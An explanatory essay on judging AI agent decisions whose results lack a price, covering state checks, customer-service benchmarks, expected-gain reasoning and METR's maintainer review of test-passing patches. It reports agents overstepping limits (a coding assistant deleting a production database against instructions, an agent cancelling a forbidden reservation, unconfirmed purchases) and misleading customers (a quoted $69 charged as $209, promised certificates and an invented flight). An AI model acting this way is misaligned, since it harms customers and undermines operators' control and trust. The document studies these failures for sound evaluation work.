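# How to Judge an AI Agent's Decision When Its Result Has No Price

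## What must be known before an agent's decision can be called good?

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built on a large language model, that takes actions as well as producing text. Companies use agents to answer customers, issue refunds, change records and repair software, often without a person approving each step. A database or log usually records what an agent did, but judging whether the decision was good is much harder, because that depends on what the agent could have known, what else it could have done, and how much the consequences matter to the people affected. Many of those consequences have no market price or agreed score.

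### Agents, environments and checks

An agent system consists of at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding, the software that gives the model tools, according to NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US government's standards institute. A tool is a function the model can call, for instance to look up an order or send an email. The agent works in a loop, in which it observes something, acts, and considers the response when choosing its next action. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, treats this loop as the defining property, which excludes chatbots that answer one question and stop, as well as fixed scripts that run the same way whatever happens. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed agents, also requires systems to be able to make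 substantial changes in their environment, rather than only talk to users.

The environment is everything outside the agent that it can observe or affect. For a support agent, that means the order database, the payment system and the customer. The environment's state is its condition at a given moment, and a state change (engineers also say "mutation") is any alteration the agent makes to it. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into reading, writing and communicating, and in its formal model only writing changes the state. This works well for databases, but a customer may act on a message the moment it arrives, so it makes sense to count a sent message as a state change too.

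Developers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with criteria for success. The criterion is often a target state, which is the end state that the benchmark's author has declared correct. After the run, a program compares the environment with the target state. It checks the environment because the agent's report can be wrong. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the standard example of an agent that finishes with "Your flight has been booked" while the database holds no reservation. A state change is verified when someone has confirmed it by inspecting the environment rather than relying on the agent's report alone.

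(Anthropic's word for the final state of the environment is "outcome". This invites confusion, because in ordinary speech the outcome of a booking includes whether the traveller got to the wedding. The result of a decision, in the sense that matters for judging it, is that wider thing.)

A company serving real customers usually has no target state, because nobody has written down the right outcome for each complaint. The common substitute is a language-model judge. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) describes this method as giving a powerful model instructions for grading other models' outputs. For agents, the judge typically reads a transcript of the conversation and tool calls, then returns a pass or a fail.

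### A late parcel

Suppose a customer of an online shop complains that a parcel is late. The shop's support agent grants a $40 credit, which appears in the ledger. The agent could instead have sent a $10 voucher or offered nothing. The chance that the customer stays with the shop is 70% with no offer, 75% with the voucher and 78% with the credit. The shop has not put a price on keeping a customer.

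The situation is ordinary, though the numbers are invented. *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Amazon's customer-service agents can now verify an order and issue the refund themselves. "No gesture" is also a reasonable option to include. *Toward An Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment on 1.5 million Uber customers who had had late rides. An apology with a coupon worked best, and in some cases sending an apology was worse than sending nothing.

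Someone who calls the $40 credit "correct" might mean any of six things:

1. The credit was really issued.
2. The agent had permission to issue it.
3. It matched the instruction the agent was working under.
4. It was the best bet on the information at the time.
5. It turned out well.
6. It did better than the voucher, or no gesture, would have done.

Each of these six claims needs different evidence, but people often confuse them because in a straightforward case all six are true.

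The ledger shows whether the credit exists, but checking whether the agent had permission also requires a rule. In the Amazon system that Wheatley describes, the agent must escalate to a human if a refund exceeds the company's pre-approved limit, and a program can check that limit without any judgment. Agents take many actions without permission. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made without the user's confirmation.

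Those cases came to light because the damage was obvious. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, describes a quieter one from a simulated airline. A customer asked to cancel a reservation, the policy did not allow it, and the agent cancelled it anyway. The conversation was polite and ended smoothly, and a language-model judge passed it. Human annotators in the same study confirmed eleven forbidden database writes, of which the judge passed at least ten. Comparing the final state with the target did catch the cancellation, but a matching final state is no proof of permission either. Cao and colleagues found violations behind 27–78% of the successes that a customer-service benchmark had reported, depending on the model and the type of task. (Their count includes telling the customer something false about the rules, and it relies on a language-model judge, so it isn't a rate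 of forbidden actions.)

An agent can also follow the rules without doing what the user asked. If the customer wanted a replacement parcel by Friday, a credit complies with policy but ignores the request. This is why Cao and colleagues score respect for the user's stated preferences separately from compliance with policy. However, departing from the expected answer is not always a fault. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a benchmark task about booking a flight. The model failed the test as written but, in Anthropic's view, gave the user a better solution, though the airline might have disagreed.

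Whether the credit was the best bet depends on the situation when the agent chose it. Helzner (2026), in *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a system that routes insurance claims either to ordinary handling or to specialists. When it decides, it has some evidence about how complex the claim is, but it can't know whether litigation will follow. What happens later is evidence about the decision, but a good decision can still have a bad result. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) makes the same point against scoring choices by their results, since the decision maker doesn't control how the uncertainty resolves.

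A good result is weaker evidence of a good decision than it seems. Suppose 70% of customers would stay without a credit and 78% stay with one. If a credit never drives anyone away, then 70 of every 78 customers who stay after getting one would have stayed anyway. A shop that counted every retained customer as a success for the credit would be wrong about most of them.

What the alternatives would have done is a separate question. *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines* (2026), which deals with agents that build machine-learning models, calls for both a score for each decision that doesn't depend on later outcomes and an analysis of whether other decisions would have done better. The analysis is hard to do in the parcel case, because the shop only sees what this customer did after the credit.

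### Expected gain over the baseline

One formula connects the claims about bets, results and alternatives:

expected gain over the baseline = E[ V(result of *a*) − V(result of *b*) | *h* ]

The action *a* is the one the agent chose, the $40 credit. The baseline *b* is the alternative action or policy we compare it with, such as the voucher or a standing rule of doing nothing. The information at the time, *h*, is everything the agent knew or could have looked up when it chose. It includes what the agent could have looked up because otherwise an agent that never opened the parcel's tracking page would be excused for not knowing what was on it. V assigns each result a number for how good it is, in dollars or points on some other scale, provided both results are measured on the same one. E is the average over the ways events might go, each weighted by its probability, and the vertical bar means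 "given".

If the gain is positive, *a* was a better bet than *b*. We call *a* the best bet if the gain is zero or more against every alternative the agent had. "It turned out well" describes only V(result of *a*), given what actually happened. "It did better than the alternative would have" describes the difference between the two V's on that one occasion, without averaging.

For the parcel, suppose that only the gesture and the customer's staying or leaving matter. Against the voucher, the expected gain is then

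0.78 · V(stays, credit) + 0.22 · V(leaves, credit) − 0.75 · V(stays, voucher) − 0.25 · V(leaves, voucher).

The probabilities are assumed for the example. The four V's have no values, and the voucher was an arbitrary choice of baseline.

The formula is a standard that somebody has to adopt. It comes from expected utility theory, in which a decision maker chooses among alternatives by combining beliefs about what will happen with preferences over the possible consequences. Helzner uses that theory as a reference point but acknowledges long-standing debates about its scope. One worry is that averages can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% can look fine on average, so Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score. A similar worry is a decent argument for making permission a separate condition,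 instead of just lowering V when the agent breaks a rule.

### Why a state check cannot fill in the formula

A state check establishes that *a* happened. This is useful because there's no point in evaluating a credit that doesn't exist, but the check provides no information about V, *b* or the average.

The first term to consider is V. Anthropic's guide includes a sample test for an agent handling a refund. Its state check requires a resolved ticket and a processed refund, and its tool-call check requires an amount of at most $100. Refunds of $5 and $95 both meet these conditions. A language-model judge also looks for empathy and a clear explanation, which are worth checking but don't show which amount was better.

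A pass can be treated as a value, 1 for reaching the target state and 0 for missing it, but then the benchmark's designer has supplied V by deciding in advance which ending is right. The check only applies that decision. This is unobjectionable for a task like "change the delivery address to this one", but for the late parcel, the right ending is what we are trying to determine.

The baseline is missing because the ledger records the credit but not the voucher the agent didn't send, let alone what the customer would have done with it. The average is missing because the customer either stays or leaves, and neither outcome reveals whether the chance of staying was 78% or 30%. Repeating the check on thousands of customers would help estimate the probability of staying after a credit, but it would not determine V or *b*. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* similarly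 describes automated testing in general as a common and useful tool that cannot meet every evaluation objective.

*Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026) specifies all the parts for a coding agent that proposes changes to a live system. A change counts as correct if it raises the average of a goal metric, such as user engagement, by at least 10% over the last version the agent adopted, without worsening the average of a guard metric, such as crashes. The last adopted version is the baseline, and engagement, subject to the limit on crashes, serves as V. Live experiments can supply estimates of the averages. The test uses a ratio and a threshold instead of the formula's plain difference, but it makes the same kind of comparison. It works because engineers can try software on many users and someone has chosen engagement as the goal. This definition of "correct" doesn't account for whether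 users come to regret the hours they spend on the product.

### What "unpriced" covers

The late parcel does have a dollar figure, the $40 in the ledger, but that is the face value of the gesture and doesn't measure what the shop got in return. A result is unpriced when it has no market price, agreed score or other accepted measure of its value, which can happen in several ways.

Sometimes a result has no price because there is no market for it. The shop can't sell this customer's goodwill, for example. In other cases the effects arrive late. A customer may drift away over a year, long after anyone is reviewing the complaint. In insurance, Helzner notes, the information needed to assess a decision can take months or years to appear. A price put on the result this week would have to include a forecast.

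Other effects fall on third parties. If other customers learn that complaining about a late parcel earns $40, they will behave differently, and human staff will have to deal with those who are refused. The record of the original complaint doesn't include these effects, and the people affected had no say in the decision.

People also value some goods, such as fair treatment or not having to argue with a support desk, differently even when they agree on every fact. Experts can disagree too. Helzner points out that two reviewers may label the same insurance claim differently, and that a label may record one office's practice at one time. Two shops given the same odds of 70%, 75% and 78% could rank the three options differently without either being wrong about the odds, if one is proud of never losing a customer and the other has thin margins.

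## What does a verified state change prove?

Benchmark designers avoid disputes like the one between the two shops by writing tasks that have only one correct end state, then checking whether the agent reached it. Restricting the tasks this way makes the check work, but it also limits what a pass can show.

### From a seeded database to a verdict

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for testing customer-service agents. Each test starts with a database of invented records. The retail version has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. A language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent can't see. The agent gets a written policy and tools for reading and changing the database. When the customer ends the conversation, a program compares the database with the target state that the task's author specified.

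In one task, a customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop accepts only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she has to choose. The language model follows a script in which Davis prefers whichever option saves the most money and wants to know how much each would save. Returning the bottle saves $54.04, and the exchange saves $41.64. The agent passes if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle, refunded to the right credit card, and if the strings "54.04" and "41.64" both appear in its messages.

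The score for a run is

r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the target and 0 otherwise, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information and 0 otherwise. Because the comparison covers the whole database, an agent that forgets the return fails, and so does one that makes the return but also cancels an unrelated order. The agent is free to look up whatever it likes along the way.

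Yao and colleagues acknowledge that r = 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success, since an agent could issue the return without asking Davis to confirm it. Cao and colleagues found a worse case in the airline version. A Mistral model told a customer an upgrade would cost $69, got the customer's agreement, and then charged $209. The run scored 1 because the target required the upgrade and the comparison did not include the price the customer had agreed to pay.

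Newer benchmarks check more. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, present Thinkingbox, a test system with 507 tasks from retail, hospitality, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. It first works out what the agent changed, then runs several checks on the result:

e = Δ(s₀, s_T, ρ)

pass = c₁ × c₂ × … × c_m

Here s₀ is the starting state, s_T the final state, and ρ the record of the conversation and tool calls. Δ extracts the side effects *e*, and each check *c* returns 1 or 0. For a refund, the checks might require that the order has the right status, the refund exists, and no other customer's record has changed. The agent fails the task if any check fails, but it can take any route to an acceptable end state.

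*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) also grades the steps an agent takes to reach the final state. The benchmark, built at the software company Salesforce, has 555 tasks, each with a "contract" of conditions. A contract can list the tools the agent must call, with which arguments and in what order, what the reply must contain, and what the final state must be. It can also forbid certain calls and protect certain records from change. In one run, the agent put through a $15.50 checkout twice, leaving the customer's loyalty balance at 310 instead of 155. Only the state check failed, because the agent's reply was fine and its tool calls passed the checks on actions and order.

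Grading replies alone would have overstated success by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points for the four systems on which Banerjee and colleagues tried the comparison. Avoiding forbidden behaviour was much easier than finishing the job. On the 165 tasks with prohibitions, agents obeyed the prohibitions in 91.2% of trials but fulfilled the whole contract in only 66.8%.

### What the author decided in advance

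All these designs need somebody to write down what counts as right. The argument about what this does to a pass is short:

1. A state check takes a record of what happened and a specification, and returns pass or fail.
2. Somebody wrote the specification, normally before the agent ran.
3. Most situations allow several end states, so the author had to accept some and rule out the others.
4. A pass therefore shows that the agent's end state is one the author accepted.
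5. Whether it also shows a wise decision depends on whether the author chose wisely.

In the Davis task, the author made a choice by writing the line about saving money. Without it, a customer might reasonably prefer the exchange, even though $54.04 is more than $41.64, and the database would end up different. In the formula for expected gain, the author put V into the customer's script. The agent still has to find the order, apply the policy and work out both amounts, and a pass is decent evidence that it can. But it doesn't have to decide what the customer's money or furniture is worth.

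Yao and colleagues say the key challenge in writing tasks is making each script lead to a unique end state. If a script leaves out the preferred payment method, for example, the simulated customer may choose differently from run to run. So they drafted each script, ran an agent on it, read the conversation and revised the script until they were certain that no ambiguity remained. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected the ones that agents rarely or never passed.

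For simple requests like a change of address, the customer and the company make the judgment, and the author only works out what their wishes imply. A matching end state is then close to proof that the agent did the right thing. In the case of the late parcel, the customer has only complained and the shop has no rule about how to respond to a complaint, so the author has to make the judgment.

Authors can also disagree about whether to penalise a forbidden action that the system blocks. In CRM-Agent-Bench, an agent that attempts one fails, even if the tool refuses the call. *AgentEval* (Gao, 2026) describes a run in which an agent tried to resolve a support ticket under the wrong person's name. The system blocked the request, and the agent tried again with the right name. The run passed because nothing improper had reached the database. Both rules are sensible, but only the first treats a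 blocked attempt as a warning sign.

What a check proves also depends on how much its specification covers. Gao graded 192 runs of τ-bench retail tasks against two specifications. The narrow one covered only whether the agent had made the requested return correctly, and 187 runs passed. The benchmark's own specification covered everything the customer had asked for, and 177 passed. In one of the ten runs that account for the difference, the agent returned a thermostat but never made the requested change to an order for a mouse. The narrow check is reliable evidence that a return happened, but not that the agent handled the whole request. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026), drawing on the measurement theorists Messick and Kane, holds that a score is no evidence about the parts of the work that the scoring didn't check.

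Benchmark designers have good reasons to leave out tasks whose correct outcome is disputed. Li and colleagues removed tasks with ambiguous goals or unverifiable outcomes, so they would have removed the late parcel. An agent's pass rate on the remaining 507 tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles cases like the parcel, no matter how accurate the checks are.

Suppose nobody has declared a target. A program can still compare the shop's database before and after the conversation and find a new row for $40, but it can't classify the row as correct, missing or extra without a list of expected changes. The shop can check general rules, such as that the credit went to the right customer, went out only once and stayed under the approved limit. A broken rule would show that something had gone wrong, but the $40 credit, the $10 voucher and no gesture at all could each satisfy every rule.

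### A task with two defensible endings

One of τ-bench's airline tasks is a good test of the argument. Sophia Taylor, a simulated customer, has a family emergency and wants to cancel a $128 basic-economy ticket. She has no insurance. The policy doesn't allow her to cancel or change the date, so the task's target is an unchanged database.

Cao and colleagues report that GPT-5, when given this task, refused to cancel or change the ticket, then offered to book a new trip two days later for $186, including insurance. Taylor accepted. The policy lets agents make new bookings, and this one would have left the old reservation unchanged.

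The agent could reasonably refuse the requests and stop there, or refuse them and book the new trip. Cao and colleagues favour the booking, and call the conversation arguably the best customer service among the cases they examined. But Taylor would pay $186 on top of $128 she can't get back, during an emergency, when another airline might be cheaper. The better ending depends on how badly she needs to make the trip and what else she could do with the money, neither of which is in the database.

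Under the state check, any booking is still a failure. GPT-5 scored 1 only because Taylor's final message contained both her "yes" and the marker that ends the conversation, so the agent had no turn left to make the booking. With one more turn, it would have made the booking and scored 0. The task also came with two plain-language conditions, that the agent should not cancel the reservation or change the flight. The new booking would have satisfied both, so the same action would fail one specification of the task and meet the other.

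(GPT-5's run wasn't spotless. Earlier on, it tried to transfer Taylor to a human after she had said she didn't want this under any circumstances.)

Mistral-Large-3 also scored 1 on this task. It told Taylor that it would cancel the ticket, which the policy forbids, and promised her a $100 certificate that she wasn't entitled to. It also offered her a made-up flight without running a search. The conversation ended before it could cancel anything, so the database didn't change. Checking the database against the target state can't distinguish this run from GPT-5's, although hardly anyone who read both conversations would rate them equally.

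### Checks that fail on their own terms

So far, we have assumed that a check at least measures agreement with its author. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that many checks don't. They distinguish two requirements for a benchmark. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to test. *Outcome validity* means that the check returns a pass if and only if the agent succeeded at the task.

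An agent that returns empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o, which passed 35%. Some of the tasks contain impossible requests, like changing a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is the same as the starting one. An agent that does nothing passes these tasks without knowing any of the airline's rules. The database should stay unchanged in these cases, but it was a mistake to treat that as a sign that the agent understood why.

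Zhu and colleagues turned such findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven in task validity, and these flaws made scores wrong by up to 100% in relative terms. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of the jobs.

For state checks, the checklist has three requirements:

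- The target must include every state that a successful agent could leave behind.
- The comparison must cover irrelevant parts of the state as well as relevant ones.
- The target must be complex enough that an agent can't hit it with a trivial change.

Taylor's new booking violates the first requirement, and the empty responses violate the spirit of the last. Designers can repair many such faults. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers identified dozens of invalid tasks in τ-bench and corrected them in a later version, τ-Bench Verified.

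A different problem is that the saved records may not show what the end state was. Gao and Zhou (2026), in *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, took completed runs from five benchmarks and wrote a checklist for each case, based on the benchmark's own claim about what success means. They then labelled each run as a pass, a fail or unknown, depending on what the stored evidence supported. If N is the number of runs, n₊ the number of supported passes and n₍?₎ the number of unknowns, the true success rate lies in the range

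[ n₊ / N , (n₊ + n₍?₎) / N ]

provided that the definite labels are right. The lower end treats every unknown run as a failure, and the upper end treats every one as a success. This isn't a confidence interval, since it has nothing to do with sampling. It only shows how much the missing evidence could matter.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Reported score | Range the evidence supports | Unknown |
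|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Operates a phone | 61.0% | 15.9–65.9% | 50.0% |
| AgentDojo | Completes tasks under attack | 80.7% | 63.7–80.3% | 16.7% |
| tau3-retail | Serves retail customers | 77.0% | 70.7–71.0% | 0.3% |
| MiniWoB | Does small web tasks | 40.0% | 39.3–39.3% | 0.0% |
| AppWorld | Works across several apps | 73.3% | 73.3–73.3% | 0.0% |

The AndroidWorld range mostly reflects poor record-keeping. Many of the stored runs lack the phone's final state, so the agents may well have done what the benchmark credited them with. The tau3-retail result casts more doubt on the check itself, because the evidence settles nearly every run and the reported score is still six points above the highest figure it supports. Gao and Zhou trace this gap to a mismatch between rewards and actions, which lets runs pass even when a required action has failed. The audit left AppWorld's score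 unchanged, so a well-built state check can support the score reported from it.

### Whether the agent had grounds for what it did

Suppose a support agent issues a refund without opening the order, and the customer happens to be entitled to it. The ledger looks exactly as it would if the agent had checked. The difference matters a lot when judging the decision, because an agent that habitually skips the check will eventually issue a wrong refund.

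Several recent benchmarks try to measure whether an agent had evidence for what it did. *EVIDENT* (2026) tests agents that use websites through the screen, and compares their ordinary success rate with a stricter one that also requires the evidence the agent observed to support its final claims. On English tasks, a Gemini agent fell from 87.14% to 55.71% under the stricter standard, and a GPT agent from 70.00% to 51.43%. Gemini's lead shrank from 17 points to about 4, so a buyer comparing the two on ordinary success would greatly overestimate the difference.

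*DataTrace* (2026) evaluates agents that search for the cause of a fault in data. It compares what the agent inspected with an accepted path to the cause, and flags a correct answer as a "lucky guess" when too little evidence supports it. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) evaluates agents that act through tools. It scores whether the agent established the relevant facts, whether those facts concerned the right record, and whether they supported the decision to act or, after investigation, not to act.

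These are improvements, but the argument about authors still applies. An author has to decide which paths to the cause are acceptable and how much evidence is enough, so an agent can still lose marks for finding a sound route the author didn't think of.

Agents can also succeed because they came across the answer. Zhu and colleagues cite KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics processors, which left the correct results in memory where agents could read them. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, call the missing information *success provenance*, meaning whether success depended on an answer that the agent picked up during the test. Finding a leaked answer in the agent's log doesn't establish this, since the agent might have succeeded without it. They therefore ran an experiment with three versions of each question:

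- CLEAN contains only the information that the benchmark allows.
- GOLD adds a source that states the correct answer.
- SHAM adds the same source with a wrong answer of the same type and similar length.

The main experiment used 135 questions based on Wikipedia, three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and four ways of reaching the sources, such as retrieval and memory. Success rates were 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points higher in GOLD than in SHAM. The two versions differ only in the planted answer, so that answer explains the gap, rather than the mere presence of an extra document. The planted answers also hid a real difference between models. In CLEAN, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the 14-billion-parameter one by 5.0 points. In GOLD, the smaller model scored 0.6 points higher, but that difference is too uncertain to show that it was better.

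These results have limits. The gap between GOLD and SHAM combines the help from a right answer with the harm from a wrong one, as Luo and Peng note. They also planted the answers, so their figures don't show how often agents find leaked answers in ordinary tests. And their tasks called for short factual answers, whereas a database task would call for an action. But the same logic applies to a refund. One could test whether the agent's decision depended on the order record by changing the record and seeing whether the decision changes too.

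### The case for state checks

State checks are still useful because they take so little work that they can be run thousands of times, which no panel of experts would agree to do. Li and colleagues gave each model 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks, or 10,140 attempts per model. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of its attempts, but all 20 times on only 47.53% of the tasks. A company that wants to know whether an agent will handle the same refund properly every day needs the second number, which takes many repeated checks to measure.

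The measure behind that number comes from Yao and colleagues, who call it pass^k, the chance that *k* attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts, the estimate for the task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. An agent that succeeds 15 times out of 20 on a task gets 0.75 for k = 1 but only about 0.02 for k = 10.

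State checks also give the same end state the same verdict every time. Yao and colleagues present this as a trade-off in which each task takes slow, careful work to prepare, but the resulting comparisons are fast and objective and replace "subjective and noisy human judgments". The checks still depend on the task writer's judgment, but the writer made it once, before seeing any agent's work, and it applies to every agent alike. Other people can read it and object to it, which is how τ-Bench Verified came about. A polite and confident transcript may also sway a model judge, but it can't change the result of a database comparison.

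A failed check can be strong evidence of failure, even if a pass is weak evidence of a good decision. But missing the target proves that the agent failed only if the task's author included every acceptable ending, and Taylor's task shows that authors sometimes don't.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They used two language models and, for 104 of the runs, two groups of human reviewers. Of the 150 verdicts, 15.3% were wrong. In 10.7% of the runs the checker had rejected valid work, and in 4.7% the task was broken, as when an agent had to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. Another 3.3% were unclear, which leaves about four in five as clear failures.

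Error rates differed by type of check. OSWorld, which inspects the final state of a desktop computer, rejected valid alternative solutions in 14.0% of the audited runs. WorkArena, which checks specific records and fields in business software, had no wrong verdicts among 24, though a true error rate of around 10% could also produce that result in so small a sample. The difference still fits the idea that failed checks are most reliable when the request leaves little room for alternatives. Dong and colleagues audited only failures, so their audit doesn't show how often passes were wrong.

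A failure also means little if the record is incomplete. When Gao removed required fields from copies of the 192 retail records, a plain checker marked every one as a failed task, although the agents' behaviour had not changed. A checker that first tested whether the record was complete correctly returned "unknown" for all of them.

A state check can easily rule out a lot of bad work if the record is complete and the rule is well specified. Programmers use tests this way, though maintainers still reject some code that passes them. If the shop's ledger shows two $40 credits for one late parcel and the rules allow one, we can tell that the agent made a mistake without knowing what the customer's goodwill is worth.

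## How often does work that passes automatic checks fail expert review?

The best evidence comes from software, because open-source projects already have expert judges. These are the maintainers, the programmers who look after a project and decide which changes go into its code. Anyone, including an agent, can propose a change as a pull request, and a maintainer then either merges it or asks for something better. In a careful 2026 comparison, maintainers would have refused roughly half of the AI-written patches that had passed the tests, even allowing for their own inconsistency. Outside software the evidence is thin, and some of it points the other way.

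### Four maintainers and 296 patches

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a comparison based on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. An agent writes a patch for an issue, and an automatic grader runs tests on the patched code. METR recruited four active maintainers: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the issues. The patches came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

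To make the reviews resemble ordinary work, METR had the maintainers read each patch on GitHub, in a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open, and either accept it or request changes. They didn't know who had written it, though METR concedes they may sometimes have guessed from the style. Two of METR's choices favoured the agents. It deleted stray debugging files from the patches, and it told the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

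If a patch failed the automatic grader, METR counted it as a failure with the maintainers too. This would be unfair if the grader often rejected good work, so METR had maintainers read 31 failing patches, covering 27 issues. They found only one issue where the grader had turned down a valid patch. (METR didn't choose the 31 at random, so this is a rough check.)

On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the grader's pass rate (standard error 2.7), after an adjustment explained in the next part. Across the three projects, the gap ranged from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest, with Sphinx at 23.3. Pytest had only one reviewer, so we can't tell whether its larger gap reflects the project's standards or the reviewer's.

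METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes successfully half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the grader's results and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These estimates are uncertain because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length, but METR considers the large difference between them robust.

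For each rejection, the maintainer gave a main reason:

- *Core functionality*: the patch doesn't resolve the issue, or has bugs.
- *Breaks other code*: the patch damages something else in the project.
- *Code quality*: the patch is verbose, say, or ignores the project's conventions.

A core-functionality rejection means the tests missed the kind of fault they exist to catch, whereas a code-quality rejection concerns something the tests weren't designed to measure. The mix of rejection reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader much more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more core faults in its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate barely rose, but many patches that would once have failed the tests now failed only on quality, which is real progress that the acceptance rate alone doesn't show. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code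 quality than the Anthropic models.

### The human patches that maintainers refused

A low acceptance rate might reflect fussy or inconsistent maintainers more than faults in the patches. METR controlled for this using the human-written patches that come with every issue in SWE-bench Verified, all of which the projects had merged. It showed the maintainers 47 of these without identifying them, and the maintainers accepted only 68%.

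METR divides the maintainers' acceptance rates by this figure:

adjusted acceptance rate = acceptance rate / 0.68

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%. The grader's pass rates need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

Without the adjustment, the average gap is 34.9 points. For both gaps to hold, the grader must have passed about 57.6% of the agents' attempts on average, and the maintainers must have accepted about 22.7%. The calculation then runs:

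57.6 − 22.7 = 34.9 (unadjusted gap)

22.7 / 0.68 ≈ 33.4 (adjusted acceptance rate)

57.6 − 33.4 = 24.2 (adjusted gap)

So the adjustment puts nearly a third of the original gap down to a strictness that human patches faced as well.

Dividing by 0.68 makes sense if maintainers accept 68% of mergeable patches, whoever wrote them, and never accept an unmergeable one. If they also accepted 10% of unmergeable patches, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that only (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or 41%, of the patches were mergeable. The 68% also comes from a control of only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between roughly 16 and 30 points. There is a gap across that whole range, but METR's standard error leaves this uncertainty out, so the 24.2-point estimate is less precise than it looks.

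Maintainers accepted only 68% of the patches that their own projects had already merged, which makes it hard to treat expert judgment as the truth that automatic checks try to approximate. One rejection is therefore weak evidence that a patch is bad. Inconsistent judgment doesn't explain all the rejections, since the issues were old and the reviewers lacked some of their usual tools. Some maintainers may also have recognised a patch as one their project had merged, which would have inflated the 68%.

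However, the disagreement was mostly about finishing touches. Maintainers also rated each patch's progress towards being mergeable, and the human patches averaged about 90%. METR reran its comparison, this time counting any patch rated above 80% as a pass. About 85% of the human patches passed. The agents' scores were still roughly half of what the grader gave them, so fussiness over details can't fully explain the gap.

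### How far the result reaches

The agents had one attempt each. A human contributor usually gets comments and tries again, and the human patches in the control were the final versions from that process. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't write mergeable code, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the faults. But a benchmark score of 60% doesn't imply that a project could merge the model's work on 60% of issues.

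The maintainers also reviewed the patches without continuous integration, the automatic tests and style checks that normally run on every pull request. METR told them the patches had passed an automatic grader, and they had to judge the rest by eye. The study covers part of one benchmark, and all the agents used the same scaffolding. The newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now several generations behind.

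The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

The study grew out of a smaller one, METR's *Research Update* from August 2025, which gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of the patches and judged that none could be merged without changes.

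None of the 15 patches in the earlier study were mergeable, compared with roughly half in the later one, but the results are compatible because only four of the 15 had passed the tests. If half of all test-passing patches were mergeable, four in a row would still fail review one time in 16. The earlier study also counted missing tests as a fault, and all four patches had that fault. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make these four mergeable, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the issues, so a patch that fails review can still save most of the work.

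### Newer models

Measurements on 2026 models mostly use a different design, in which experts write down their standards and a program or a language model applies them. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. They marked a criterion as a "blocker" if failing it would stop them from merging a patch. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and other patches earn a weighted score for the criteria they meet.

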